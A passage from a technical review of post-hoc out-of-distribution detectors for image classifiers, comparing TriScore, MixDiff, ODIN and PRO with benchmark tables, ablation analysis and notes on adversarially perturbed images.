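On both convolutional networks, energy alone beat every combination in the table. Adding consistency made it 2.3 points worse on ResNet-50 and 1.9 points worse on RegNet. The average gain came entirely from the transformers, where energy alone was weak. On ViT-B/16, combining the two did better than energy alone but worse than consistency alone.

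The formula for averaging two scores would predict the losses on the convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, energy and consistency had a rank correlation of 0.71 among familiar images. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spreads, adding a second score with that correlation helps only if the gap between its averages for familiar and unfamiliar images is at least 85% as wide as the first score's gap. The AUROC values imply that consistency's gap was about 72% as wide as energy's. On RegNet, it had to be at least 74% as wide and was about 66%.

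The boundary branch also correlates closely with consistency, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.89 on familiar images. This is expected, because a prediction that is close to changing is more likely to change when the image is flipped. Kalita and Singh derive the conditions under which stability adds anything to softmax confidence.

Gursoy and Mansard's ablations also leave out the simple alternative of averaging MSP or the energy score over the same three views. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether measuring disagreement is a better use of the extra passes than averaging confidence.

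### Comparison with other post-hoc detectors

Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 single detectors on the same networks. Seven had a higher average AUROC than TriScore on ordinary outliers: CADRef, GEN, ViM, PRO, k-nearest neighbours, NCI and the maximum logit. CADRef compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, GEN is a generalised entropy of the class probabilities, and PRO searches for a small pixel change. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, was the best detector on ResNet-50 but did badly on the transformers.

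The table gives AUROC for some of these detectors. The last column shows the average for deliberately perturbed images instead of ordinary outliers.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean | Mean, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRef | 88.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 58.8 |
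| TriScore | 80.0 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 65.8 |
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 59.9 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| SCALE | 88.9 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 58.7 |

GEN, which uses one forward pass, beat TriScore on every network for ordinary outliers. TriScore's average was only 0.4 points above MSP's. The top logit's lead over the next four, which is one component of the boundary branch, reached 83.1% alone on the same measure.

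Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore ranks in the middle of the compared methods on ordinary outliers. They say this is because TriScore, unlike CADRef and ViM, does not use the features of the training images. That can't explain GEN's lead, because GEN does not use those features either. They argue in TriScore's favor that it avoids severe failures on particular networks, such as SCALE's on ViT-B/16, and does better on perturbed images.

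### Deliberately perturbed images

The perturbed images are familiar ImageNet photographs that an attack has altered to make the classifier mislabel them. Gursoy and Mansard used ten attacks, seven of which could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The altered images still belong to their original classes, so these tests measure whether a detector can recognise tampering rather than new classes.

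Consistency may help detect attacks because an attack fits its changes to one arrangement of pixels, and a flip or crop may disrupt them. An older defence called feature squeezing, which Kalita and Singh place in the same family, flags an image as manipulated if the model's prediction changes after smoothing or a reduction in colour depth. In Gursoy and Mansard's isolation results for ResNet-50, consistency had an AUROC of 70.0% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, while energy was no better than chance at 49.8%. Consistency reached only 56.7% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that alters the label.

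TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors on all four networks, from 62.1% on ResNet-50 to 72.0% on RegNet. It beat GEN by 6.6 points on ResNet-50 but by only 0.4 on Swin-T, where bootstrapping the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.82 points for the difference. The gate mattered more here than on ordinary outliers. Averaging the branches equally gave an AUROC of only 61.9%, compared with 65.8% for the gated version.

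Part of the advantage comes simply from combining detectors. Gursoy and Mansard merged the rankings from GEN, k-nearest neighbours and MSP for an average AUROC of 66.8%, a point higher than TriScore's. That combination requires storing and searching the features of all 1.28 million training images. Without those features, a combination of GEN, MSP and a gradient-based score reached 63.2%.

An AUROC of 66% also leaves most perturbed images undetected at a practical threshold. When set to flag 5% of familiar images, TriScore caught between 6.4% and 13.2% of the perturbed ones, depending on the network. On all four networks, at least one branch alone caught slightly more.

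TriScore fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Gursoy and Mansard modelled an attacker who adjusts an image's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it and TriScore classes it as familiar. The table shows the share of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector missed, again with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images.

| Attacker | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
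|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 77.0 | 44.7 | 33.2 | 16.3 |
| Knows the detector | 96.0 | 97.2 | 86.5 | 99.3 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the low detection rates in the earlier test, where TriScore caught only 6.8% of perturbed images on Swin-T. Here, only 16.3% both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, so either this attack was much easier to detect than the usual ten or it often failed to fool the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard do not discuss the difference, but they conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it.

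### Conflicting ablation results

The paper has two sets of ablations, one comparing individual branches with simpler alternatives and the other testing combinations. The two sets give different results for the same branches.

| Branch and test | AUROC, individual branches | AUROC, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, ordinary outliers | 78.66 | 79.0 |
| Consistency, perturbed images | 61.16 | 55.4 |
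| Boundary, ordinary outliers | 84.50 | 76.8 |
| Boundary, perturbed images | 59.47 | 63.2 |

On perturbed images, consistency was the better of these two branches in one set of results and much worse than the other branch in the second set. The sets also average the ordinary outlier datasets differently, but this can't explain the conflict, because the results for single attacks differ too. On Swin-T under AutoAttack, for example, consistency's AUROC was 62.3% in one set and 50.5% in the other.

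The energy results suggest that the two sets used different versions of the method. On three of the four networks, the energy branch in the combination tests gives almost exactly the same results as the standard energy score, which does not correct for each class's average logit. Until someone reruns both sets with the same code, the contribution of consistency on perturbed images remains uncertain. Its small average gain on ordinary outliers is also uncertain because that estimate comes from the combination tests too.

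### Choice of transforms and running cost

Gursoy and Mansard also varied the transforms, and report the full detector's AUROC on perturbed images.

| Transforms | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 61.32 | 72.85 | 63.02 | 68.07 | 66.3 |
| Flip and crop | 62.14 | 72.05 | 63.10 | 65.90 | 65.8 |
| Flip, crop and brightness change | 62.39 | 69.98 | 62.22 | 64.01 | 64.6 |

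The flip alone had the highest average but was not the best choice on every network. Adding a brightness change helped slightly on ResNet-50 and hurt on the other three. Gursoy and Mansard had fixed the flip and crop in advance and kept them after seeing these results, which avoids the selection problem in *TTA-OOD*. They give no matching breakdown for ordinary outliers, so an engineer who wants to detect new classes can't tell from this table whether to drop the crop.

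The full detector needs three forward passes and three backward passes, although the backward passes go only as far as the late features. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with one H100 GPU, TriScore took 65.4 seconds, including setup, compared with 25.6 for MSP and 380.4 for k-nearest neighbours. A consistency score alone would need only the three forward passes. Adding it to the boundary branch requires no further passes, because both branches use the same three views.

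## Comparing the test image with familiar images under the same mixing

A consistency score can be low because the prediction is unstable or because the transform was destructive, such as a crop that cuts out the object. MixDiff controls for the transform's effect by applying the same transform to familiar images of the predicted class and comparing the results. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* introduced the method in August 2024 for classifiers behind a remote interface, where an engineer can send images and read outputs but can't access weights, activations or gradients.

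### The procedure

The transform is Mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel. MixDiff uses it in six steps:

1. Pass the test image x through the classifier and note the predicted class c.
2. Take M stored familiar images labelled c. These are the reference images.
3. Blend the test image with each of N auxiliary images a, giving λx + (1 − λ)a. At λ = 0.75, the blend is three quarters test image. Repeat this for R values of λ.
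4. Blend every reference image with the same auxiliary images in the same proportions.
5. Score each blend of the test image. For the reference images, average the M outputs for each auxiliary image and λ, then score the average.
6. Subtract the reference score from the test image's score for each auxiliary image and λ, average the differences, and add the result, multiplied by a constant γ, to the original score.

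The formula is

S_MixDiff(x) = S(x) + γ × average over a and λ of [S(λx + (1 − λ)a) − S_ref(c, a, λ)]

where S_ref is the reference score from step 5.

In the paper's main example, CLIP confidently labels a photograph of a train "bus", and the auxiliary image is a camel. The table adds a second auxiliary image, a chair, and uses invented MSP values for half-and-half blends.

| Image | Original MSP | Blended with camel | Blended with chair |
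|---|---|---|---|
| Train, labelled "bus" | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Bus, labelled "bus" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Reference buses | not used | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The train's blends score 0.25 and 0.14 lower than the reference blends, an average difference of −0.195. With γ = 2, the train's final score is 0.94 − 0.39 = 0.55. The real bus, which initially scored lower than the train, has differences of −0.02 and +0.02. These cancel, so its score stays at 0.90, well above the train's final score.

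### Why a blend might expose an outlier

Lee, Byun and colleagues argue that CLIP gives too much weight to the few features the train shares with buses, and that these features are more brittle than those of a real bus. Their evidence comes from class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class. Adding the camel changed the map for "bus" much more on the train than on an actual bus.

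They also tested this on outliers from CIFAR-100 that MSP had accepted as familiar. Blending tended to change the map for the wrongly predicted class more than the map for the true class. A detector needs outliers to change more than familiar images do, but this test does not show that they do, because both maps come from the same outliers.

The paper's mathematical account uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Replacing a small share t = 1 − λ of the test image moves it a short way towards the auxiliary image. If g(t) is the score after that move, then

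g(t) ≈ g(0) + t g′(0) + ½t² g″(0)

The first term is the original score. The second depends on how steeply the score changes in the direction of the auxiliary image, and the third on how that steepness changes. An engineer who can't compute the classifier's gradients can therefore get some information about them from a blended image. The approximation is only guaranteed to be close for small t, but the experiments include blends that are seven eighths auxiliary image.

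### What the theorem proves

The theorem states that if a linear classifier with two classes gives an outlier and a reference image the same label, but is more confident about the outlier, then there is an auxiliary image whose blend with the outlier looks less familiar than its blend with the reference image.

Suppose that in a linear classifier, "bus" leads the other class by 3 logits for the train and by 2 for a reference bus. In an equal blend of two images, the lead is the average of their individual leads.

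| Lead of "bus" in the auxiliary image | Train blend: lead, MSP | Reference blend: lead, MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5, 0.971 | 3.0, 0.953 |
| −1 | 1.0, 0.731 | 0.5, 0.622 |
| −8 | −2.5, 0.924 | −3.0, 0.953 |

Only the third auxiliary image exposes the outlier. It pushes both blends into the other class, but the train's blend ends up slightly less far into that class and is therefore less confident. Any auxiliary image with a lead below −2.5 would have this effect, but none with a higher lead would. The theorem therefore does not show that a randomly chosen auxiliary image will expose an outlier.

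The published proof uses the quadratic approximation and has a gap. With leads of 3 and 2 and equal blending, no auxiliary image satisfies the proof's approximate inequality. The exact scores still support the conclusion. The paper's extension to the maximum logit assumes that the outlier is less confident than the reference image, which excludes the overconfident outliers that the theorem is about.

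The theorem also isn't specific to outliers. A linear classifier's output for a blend depends only on its outputs for the two images, so a real bus with a lead of 3 would get the same blended scores as the train. If MixDiff detects brittle features, it does so because real networks are not linear.

### Results with CLIP

The main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/32 and five benchmarks that divide the classes of small-image datasets into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The CIFAR-10 benchmark has six familiar classes and four unfamiliar, CIFAR-100 has 20 and 80, and TinyImageNet has 20 and 180. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 as familiar classes and 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar ones. The researchers chose the settings for all five benchmarks using a separate dataset, Caltech101, rather than the test data.

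| Score | Average AUROC, original | Average AUROC, MixDiff |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| Energy | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Maximum logit | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Entropy | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| MCM | 89.6 | 90.4 |

The gains are small but occur for every score. With probabilities as the output, MixDiff also raised entropy's average AUROC by 0.8 to 1.1 points for four CLIP networks of different sizes.

FPR95 (here the share of familiar images flagged) hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 58.8% to 58.4% for entropy and from 60.4% to 60.1% for MSP, but rose slightly for the maximum logit and the energy score.

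MixDiff helped much more when the classifier mislabelled many of the familiar images. It raised entropy's AUROC from 85.7% to 89.1% when a quarter of the familiar images were misclassified, and from 65.2% to 72.1% when all of them were. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores based on a classifier's outputs measure whether a prediction is unconfident, not whether the image comes from another distribution. This objection also applies to MixDiff, but MixDiff seems to reduce the harm when familiar images get poor predictions.

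The researchers also attacked the images with pixel changes of at most 1/255, designed to make the classifier confident about outliers. On CIFAR-10, entropy's AUROC fell from 89.9% to 13.8%. Adding MixDiff raised it only to 31.8%, so attacked outliers were still usually ranked as more familiar than the familiar images.

### What the reference images contribute

The ablations show that blending alone does not produce the gain. The table gives AUROC for entropy when the interface returns only probabilities.

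| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 89.9 | 79.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| Full MixDiff | 91.1 | 80.9 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 82.9 | 89.9 |
| Without the comparison | 89.4 | 79.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
| Reference images from any class | 89.5 | 79.6 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 81.7 | 89.0 |

Without the comparison, MixDiff adds the scores of the blends to the original score, much as CoVer does with corrupted copies. This turns a gain of 0.8 points into a loss of 0.1. Drawing the reference images at random from all the familiar classes, rather than from the predicted class, gives the same average.

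The formula explains why the last two rows are almost identical. If the auxiliary images are fixed, the reference term depends only on the predicted class, so MixDiff amounts to averaging confidence over the blends and subtracting a constant for that class. If the reference images don't depend on the predicted class, the constant is the same for every test image and can't change the ranking. The reference images therefore correct for differences between classes, such as buses keeping their label under blending better than cats do.

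The correction may not need blending. An engineer could record the average score of unblended familiar images in each class and subtract it from the test image's score, with no extra passes. The paper's ablations do not include this version.

Another result suggests that brittle pixel features may not be essential either. When Lee, Byun and colleagues blended CLIP's feature vectors instead of the images, entropy's average AUROC rose to 90.0%, as large a gain as with pixel blending. Apart from any rescaling of the blended vector, its logits are a weighted average of the two images' logits, so blending features adds almost no information about the test image.

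MixDiff separates outliers from familiar images that have nearly equal MSPs, and the paper presents this as evidence that the method adds information beyond the MSP. As with CoVer, regression to the mean could produce part of this separation.

### When only labels are available

When an interface returns only the predicted label, MixDiff checks how often the reference blends get the same label as the test image's blend. If the train–camel blend is labeled "camel" but only 3 of 15 bus–camel blends are, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is evidence that the test image is an outlier. MixDiff averages these differences over the auxiliary images and λ values.

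Average AUROC was 63.2% when the auxiliaries were random familiar images, compared with 49.8% for random scores. It fell to 58.4% when they were other reference images of the predicted class, perhaps because a blend of two bus images is nearly always classified as "bus" and so reveals little.

Random scores are a weak baseline. Label disagreement between views also works without probabilities and needs no reference images. Gursoy and Mansard measured about the same AUROC for it, but on different networks and outliers, so the two methods still need a direct comparison.

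### Extra passes and unsure reference images

Each test image needs N × R extra passes, where N is the number of auxiliary images and R is the number of λ values. When logits are available, the chosen settings are 14 auxiliary images and seven values of λ, which require 98 extra passes. Two extra passes were enough to beat plain entropy on CIFAR-100, but with few auxiliary images the result depends more on which ones the engineer uses.

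With 15 reference images per class, the reference blends take another 1,470 passes per class, or 29,400 for 20 classes. An engineer can compute them once if the auxiliary images are fixed. In the main experiments, the auxiliary images were the other test images in the same batch, so an image's score depended on its batch and could involve blends with outliers. Switching to random familiar images lowered average AUROC by only 0.2 points when probabilities were available.

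MixDiff also relies on the classifier being reasonably confident about the reference images. Lee, Byun and colleagues showed this by restricting the reference pool to the familiar images with the most uncertain predictions. If the classifier is unsure about a bus image, that image may lose its label as easily as the train image does when each is blended with a camel, which removes the contrast between them.

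The classifier's training might matter too. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), training networks on blended images reduced AUROC by 3.61% for MSP and 15.34% for the energy score. A user of a remote classifier may not know whether its developer trained it this way.

### Later methods for restricted access

*Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on test-time adaptation, defines strict black-box access as seeing the full list of class probabilities but not the logits. It finds that most commercial interfaces return probabilities and that providers hide logits to reduce the risk of model theft.

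An engineer who can see only a classifier's probabilities can still compute logit margins, or MSP at any temperature, because the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all the classes. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the logarithm of 0.936/0.047 recovers the margin of 3 between the first two logits. The energy score and the maximum logit cannot be computed this way because they depend on the missing constant. Rounding can also spoil the calculation, since a class that trails the top class by 15 logits has a probability about three million times smaller.

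This weakens the claim by Lee, Byun and colleagues that no existing method for improving scores works with probabilities alone. They list temperature scaling as needing logits, but MCM is MSP at a higher temperature than CLIP normally uses. MCM reached 89.6% with one pass, compared with 89.9% for MixDiff with entropy. MixDiff's remaining advantage is that it can be combined with MCM, which raised the average to 90.4% in the logit experiments.

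Newer one-pass scores are also competitors. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogitGap, the top logit's average lead over the next few, and reports better detection than MCM on CLIP. LogitGap uses only differences between logits, so it can be computed from full probabilities. The published rule for choosing how many logits to include uses internal features, but an engineer could fix that number in advance. GEN also needs only probabilities, and it beat MSP in Gursoy and Mansard's tests. The MixDiff paper cites GEN but does not test it.

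No later study appears to have rerun MixDiff, and Gursoy and Mansard did not include it among the 15 detectors they compared with TriScore. Several newer perturbation methods don't fit MixDiff's setting. For example, *AdaSCALE* (2025) uses the finding that small pixel changes shift an outlier's strongest activations more than a familiar image's, but measuring that shift requires access to the network's internal activations.

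It is also unclear how well MixDiff would work with many familiar classes, since none of its five benchmarks has more than 20. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the same small perturbation shifted the MSP of familiar images more in networks with more classes. The CLIP results may also depend on the captions, because *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that detectors based on vision-language models like CLIP were more vulnerable to changes in wording than to changes in the image.

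A model with restricted access may also return something other than a list of probabilities for a whole image. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), for example, study object detectors offered as cloud services, where applying CLIP to individual objects loses the surrounding context.

In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) asked chatbots that accept images to state a confidence for each familiar class and for "none of these classes". On a benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 83.5% for a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 and 73.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures cover only replies in the requested format, which GPT-4o gave 85% of the time. All three systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. However, the "none of these classes" option lets a model reject an image directly, which an ordinary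 classifier cannot do.

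## Computing a pixel change for each image at inference

An engineer with access to the classifier's gradients can compute, for each image, the small pixel change that moves the image's score the most. Flips, corruptions and blends don't depend on how the classifier responds to the image. ODIN changes the pixels to raise the score, and PRO changes them to lower it.

### The ODIN step

Let S(x) be the MSP of image x, and let g be the gradient of log S, which gives the rate at which log S changes with each pixel value. A small change δ alters log S by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term per pixel value. If no value may move by more than ε, each term is largest when δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ. The altered image and its score are therefore

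x̃ = x + ε · sign(g)

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

For a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.01, the pixel changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and log S rises by about 0.045. Attackers use the same kind of step in the opposite direction, to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN takes one step and uses the altered image's MSP as the score. This requires two forward passes and one backward pass. The predicted class still comes from the original image.

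The gain is proportional to the total size of the gradient, so the step separates the groups only if familiar images have larger gradients than outliers. Liang and colleagues found that they did for most of their outlier datasets, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. This also held on average when they compared familiar images and outliers with the same MSP. Their analysis does not show that it must hold for other networks. With a large ε the approximation breaks down, and they found that detection gets worse.

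### What the temperature does

ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature T, usually 1,000, which brings every MSP close to 1/K for K classes. Let U₁ be the top logit's average lead over the other logits, and U₂ the average of the squared leads. At high temperatures, the ranking of images depends on

U₁ − U₂/(2T)

Liang and colleagues found that U₁ tends to be larger for familiar images, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, U₂ also tends to be larger for familiar ones, which hurts detection. For an image of a dog, the top logit may be only slightly higher than the logit for "cat" but much higher than the one for "truck", whereas an outlier's remaining logits are often close together. Raising T enough makes the U₂ term negligible.

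| Image | Leads over the other two classes | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 and 9 | 0.731 | 0.33444 |
| Outlier | 4 and 4 | 0.965 | 0.33422 |

The temperature also changes how much the pixel step affects the score. With two classes, log S changes with the logit margin at a rate of (1 − S)/T. At T = 1, this rate is about 140 times smaller for a margin of 8 than for a margin of 3, so saturation almost eliminates the step's effect on the score for very confident images. At T = 1,000, the two rates are nearly equal, and the increase in log S depends on how steeply the margin changes with the pixels.

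### Separating the two effects

In its best-known result, from 2017, ODIN reduced FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The classifier was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the outliers were crops of TinyImageNet photographs.

Most of that improvement came from the temperature. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately on each outlier dataset, and for crops of LSUN scenes they chose T = 1,000 and ε = 0, meaning no pixel step. They also tried the settings from each dataset on the others. This gives a comparison of FPR95 with and without the step:

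| Outliers | MSP | T = 1,000, no step | T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

The step roughly halved the remaining errors on the three resized datasets, including iSUN, but increased errors on cropped LSUN. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise describes temperature as generally the more effective of the two components.

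The step can be very effective without temperature scaling, at least on outliers that look like nothing in the training data. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on two kinds of random noise, Liang and colleagues chose T = 1, which applies no temperature scaling. The step alone reduced FPR95 from 88.3% and 95.4% to below 1%.

Near outliers were already much harder to detect in 2017. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the full method raised AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the roles reversed, AUROC rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

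### Choosing the step without outliers

ODIN's tuning used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which a deployed system would not have. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a rule that needs only familiar images. The rule tries six values of ε from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keeps the one with the highest average score on held-out familiar images. Halving the chosen value can correct for overshooting on the coarse grid.

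The rule assumes that a step which raises familiar scores a lot will raise outlier scores less. If a step lifted the familiar mean from 0.80 to 0.90 and the outlier mean from 0.60 to 0.75, the rule would favour it even though the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. The grid also has no zero, so the rule can't turn the step off.

Hsu and colleagues' other change requires training a new classifier, so it is not post-hoc. They argue that softmax probabilities assume the image is familiar. For example, if an outlier has a 10% chance of being familiar, and a 9% chance of being both familiar and a dog, its probability of being a dog, given that it is familiar, is 90%. Their network computes each logit as a ratio h/g, hoping that h will act like the 9% and g like the 10%. The detector uses either the largest h or g as its score.

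Hsu and colleagues also distinguish semantic shift, where the class is new, from non-semantic shift, where a known class appears in a new form such as a sketch. They found that the two kinds of shift differ significantly in difficulty on DomainNet, which contains images in several styles. Good results on sketches are therefore weak evidence that an ODIN-like method can detect new classes. Flagging a sketch of a known class would even count as an error in OpenOOD.

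### i-ODIN and the size of the step

ODIN does badly on many of the OpenOOD benchmarks. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) proposes i-ODIN, which applies ODIN's step only to the pixel values with the largest gradients. Changing a single colour-channel value worked best on every benchmark. The table compares the AUROC of both methods with that of two scores that use no step. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 figures for those two scores come from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which used the same benchmark and reports the same ODIN results.

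| Familiar set and outliers | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | i-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 87.52 | 82.87 | 87.92 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 91.10 | 87.96 | 90.99 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 | 81.05 | 79.90 | 81.10 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76 | 79.67 | 79.28 | 79.69 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02 | 76.46 | 74.75 | 76.93 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23 | 89.57 | 89.47 | 89.64 |

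i-ODIN beats ODIN in every row, but it is always within half a point of the maximum logit. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing one of them by a tiny amount is almost the same as taking no step. The likeliest explanation is that ODIN's full step was harmful and i-ODIN nearly removes it. Running ODIN with ε = 0 would show whether the one changed value contributes anything.

OpenOOD's version of ODIN may also perform worse than it could because, according to Regmi, OpenOOD specifies only two step sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028. Liang and colleagues sometimes chose 0.0002 or no step.

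The full step still helps on some far outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network shown handwritten digits, ODIN reached an AUROC of 95.24%, compared with 93.45% for i-ODIN and 92.63% for MSP.

### PRO and the search for the lowest score

PRO (Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection), a 2025 method, starts from the opposite expectation, that small changes can lower an outlier's score more than a familiar image's. Ideally, it would find the lowest score among all images whose pixel values differ from the original's by at most ε. In practice it approximates this search:

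1. Compute the score of the original image and record it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Score the new image and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved K times, then return the lowest recorded score.

The final score can't exceed the original one, even if a step overshoots and raises the score, as large steps did for many outliers. The published algorithm doesn't limit the total change to ε, so K steps can move a pixel value by up to Kε.

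The researchers considered up to seven steps, with step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.01 in normalised pixel values. For MSP, their example settings are three steps of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, five of 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and three of 0.0005 on ImageNet. Three steps take four forward and three backward passes. Like other tuned methods in OpenOOD, this method is tuned on the benchmark's validation data, which includes outliers.

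### When both directions help, and when neither does

ODIN and PRO seem to rely on contradictory assumptions. A small pixel change in one direction raises an image's score about as much as the opposite change lowers it. If the scores of familiar images change faster than those of outliers, raising both widens the gap between them and lowering both narrows it. If the scores of outliers change faster, the reverse is true.

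ODIN and PRO can both help only if the scores curve as pixel values change. Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and changing it by t changes the score from S to S + at + bt², where a is the slope and b the curvature. ODIN uses a step of t = 1 and PRO uses t = −1.

| Case | Familiar image's score | Outlier's score | Original gap | Gap after moving up | Gap after moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
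| Straight lines | 0.80 + 0.10t | 0.60 + 0.05t | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Outlier near a peak | 0.80 + 0.06t + 0.04t² | 0.60 + 0.11t − 0.09t² | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Familiar image near a peak | 0.80 + 0.11t − 0.09t² | 0.60 + 0.06t + 0.04t² | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second case, the outlier is close to the top of a narrow peak, so its score can rise only a little but can fall a lot. Moving up takes the familiar image's score to 0.90 and the outlier's to 0.62, while moving down takes them to 0.78 and 0.40. The third case swaps the shapes, and both methods fail. In general, moving in either direction widens the gap if the familiar image's b exceeds the outlier's by more than the difference between their slopes.

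The two papers' results can also both be correct because the papers measured different quantities. PRO's plots show changes in MSP at ordinary temperatures, where many familiar images have an MSP near 1 that barely changes. Liang and colleagues measured gradients of log MSP, including at T = 1,000, where saturation has little effect.

Saturation can't fully explain PRO's results, because a version of PRO with T = 1,000 also did well on CIFAR-10. Its average AUROC over six outlier datasets was 91.48%, compared with 86.26% for ODIN and 89.83% for plain MSP. On that ResNet-18, lowering the score appears to work better than raising it, even without saturation.

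### PRO on ordinary and robust CIFAR networks

The PRO paper argues that adversarial training should help. This training minimises the loss on the worst small perturbation of each training image. For example, if the average worst-case loss on familiar images is below 0.2, their average worst-case MSP must be above e^−0.2, or about 0.82. The proof gives a lower bound on this average for familiar images but doesn't show that outliers fall below it.

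The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over six outlier datasets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. From here on in this section, FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged. The ordinary results average three training runs of ResNet-18, while the robust results come from a single network, LRR.

| Score | Ordinary networks | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83 / 37.21 | 91.63 / 32.85 |
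| MSP with PRO | 90.06 / 31.38 | 91.62 / 26.36 |
| GEN | 90.30 / 41.04 | 92.14 / 42.85 |
| GEN with PRO | 91.79 / 29.60 | 95.00 / 19.82 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 92.19 / 27.52 | 93.27 / 30.04 |
| ODIN | 86.26 / 63.81 | 78.77 / 68.73 |

PRO hardly changed MSP's AUROC but reduced its FPR95 by about six points on both kinds of network. This fits the aim of the search, because FPR95 under this definition depends on the highest-scoring outliers. The effect was strongest on near outliers such as CIFAR-100, where PRO lowered the ordinary networks' FPR95 from 53.08% to 38.22%. On handwritten digits, PRO raised FPR95 from 23.64% to 28.73%.

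GEN with PRO gained 2.86 points of AUROC on the robust network, but the gain may be specific to LRR. On the three other robust CIFAR-10 models in the appendix, the gains were 0.46, 0.08 and 0.14 points. The paper calls these models adversarially trained, but they were chosen mainly for robustness to common corruptions such as noise and blur, so the argument about worst-case loss may not apply to them.

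The benefits shrink on datasets with more classes. On ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, PRO raised MSP's AUROC by about half a point on both near and far outliers, but made FPR95 slightly worse on near outliers. On ImageNet, it raised MSP's AUROC from 76.02% to 76.90% on near outliers and from 85.23% to 85.54% on far ones, but made GEN worse on both. The researchers attribute the smaller benefits to familiar images' scores shifting more in networks trained on these datasets.

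### The 2026 rerun on ImageNet

Gursoy and Mansard compared detectors, including ODIN and PRO. The table shows AUROC on ordinary outliers, with the near and far groups weighted equally.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 | 82.27 |
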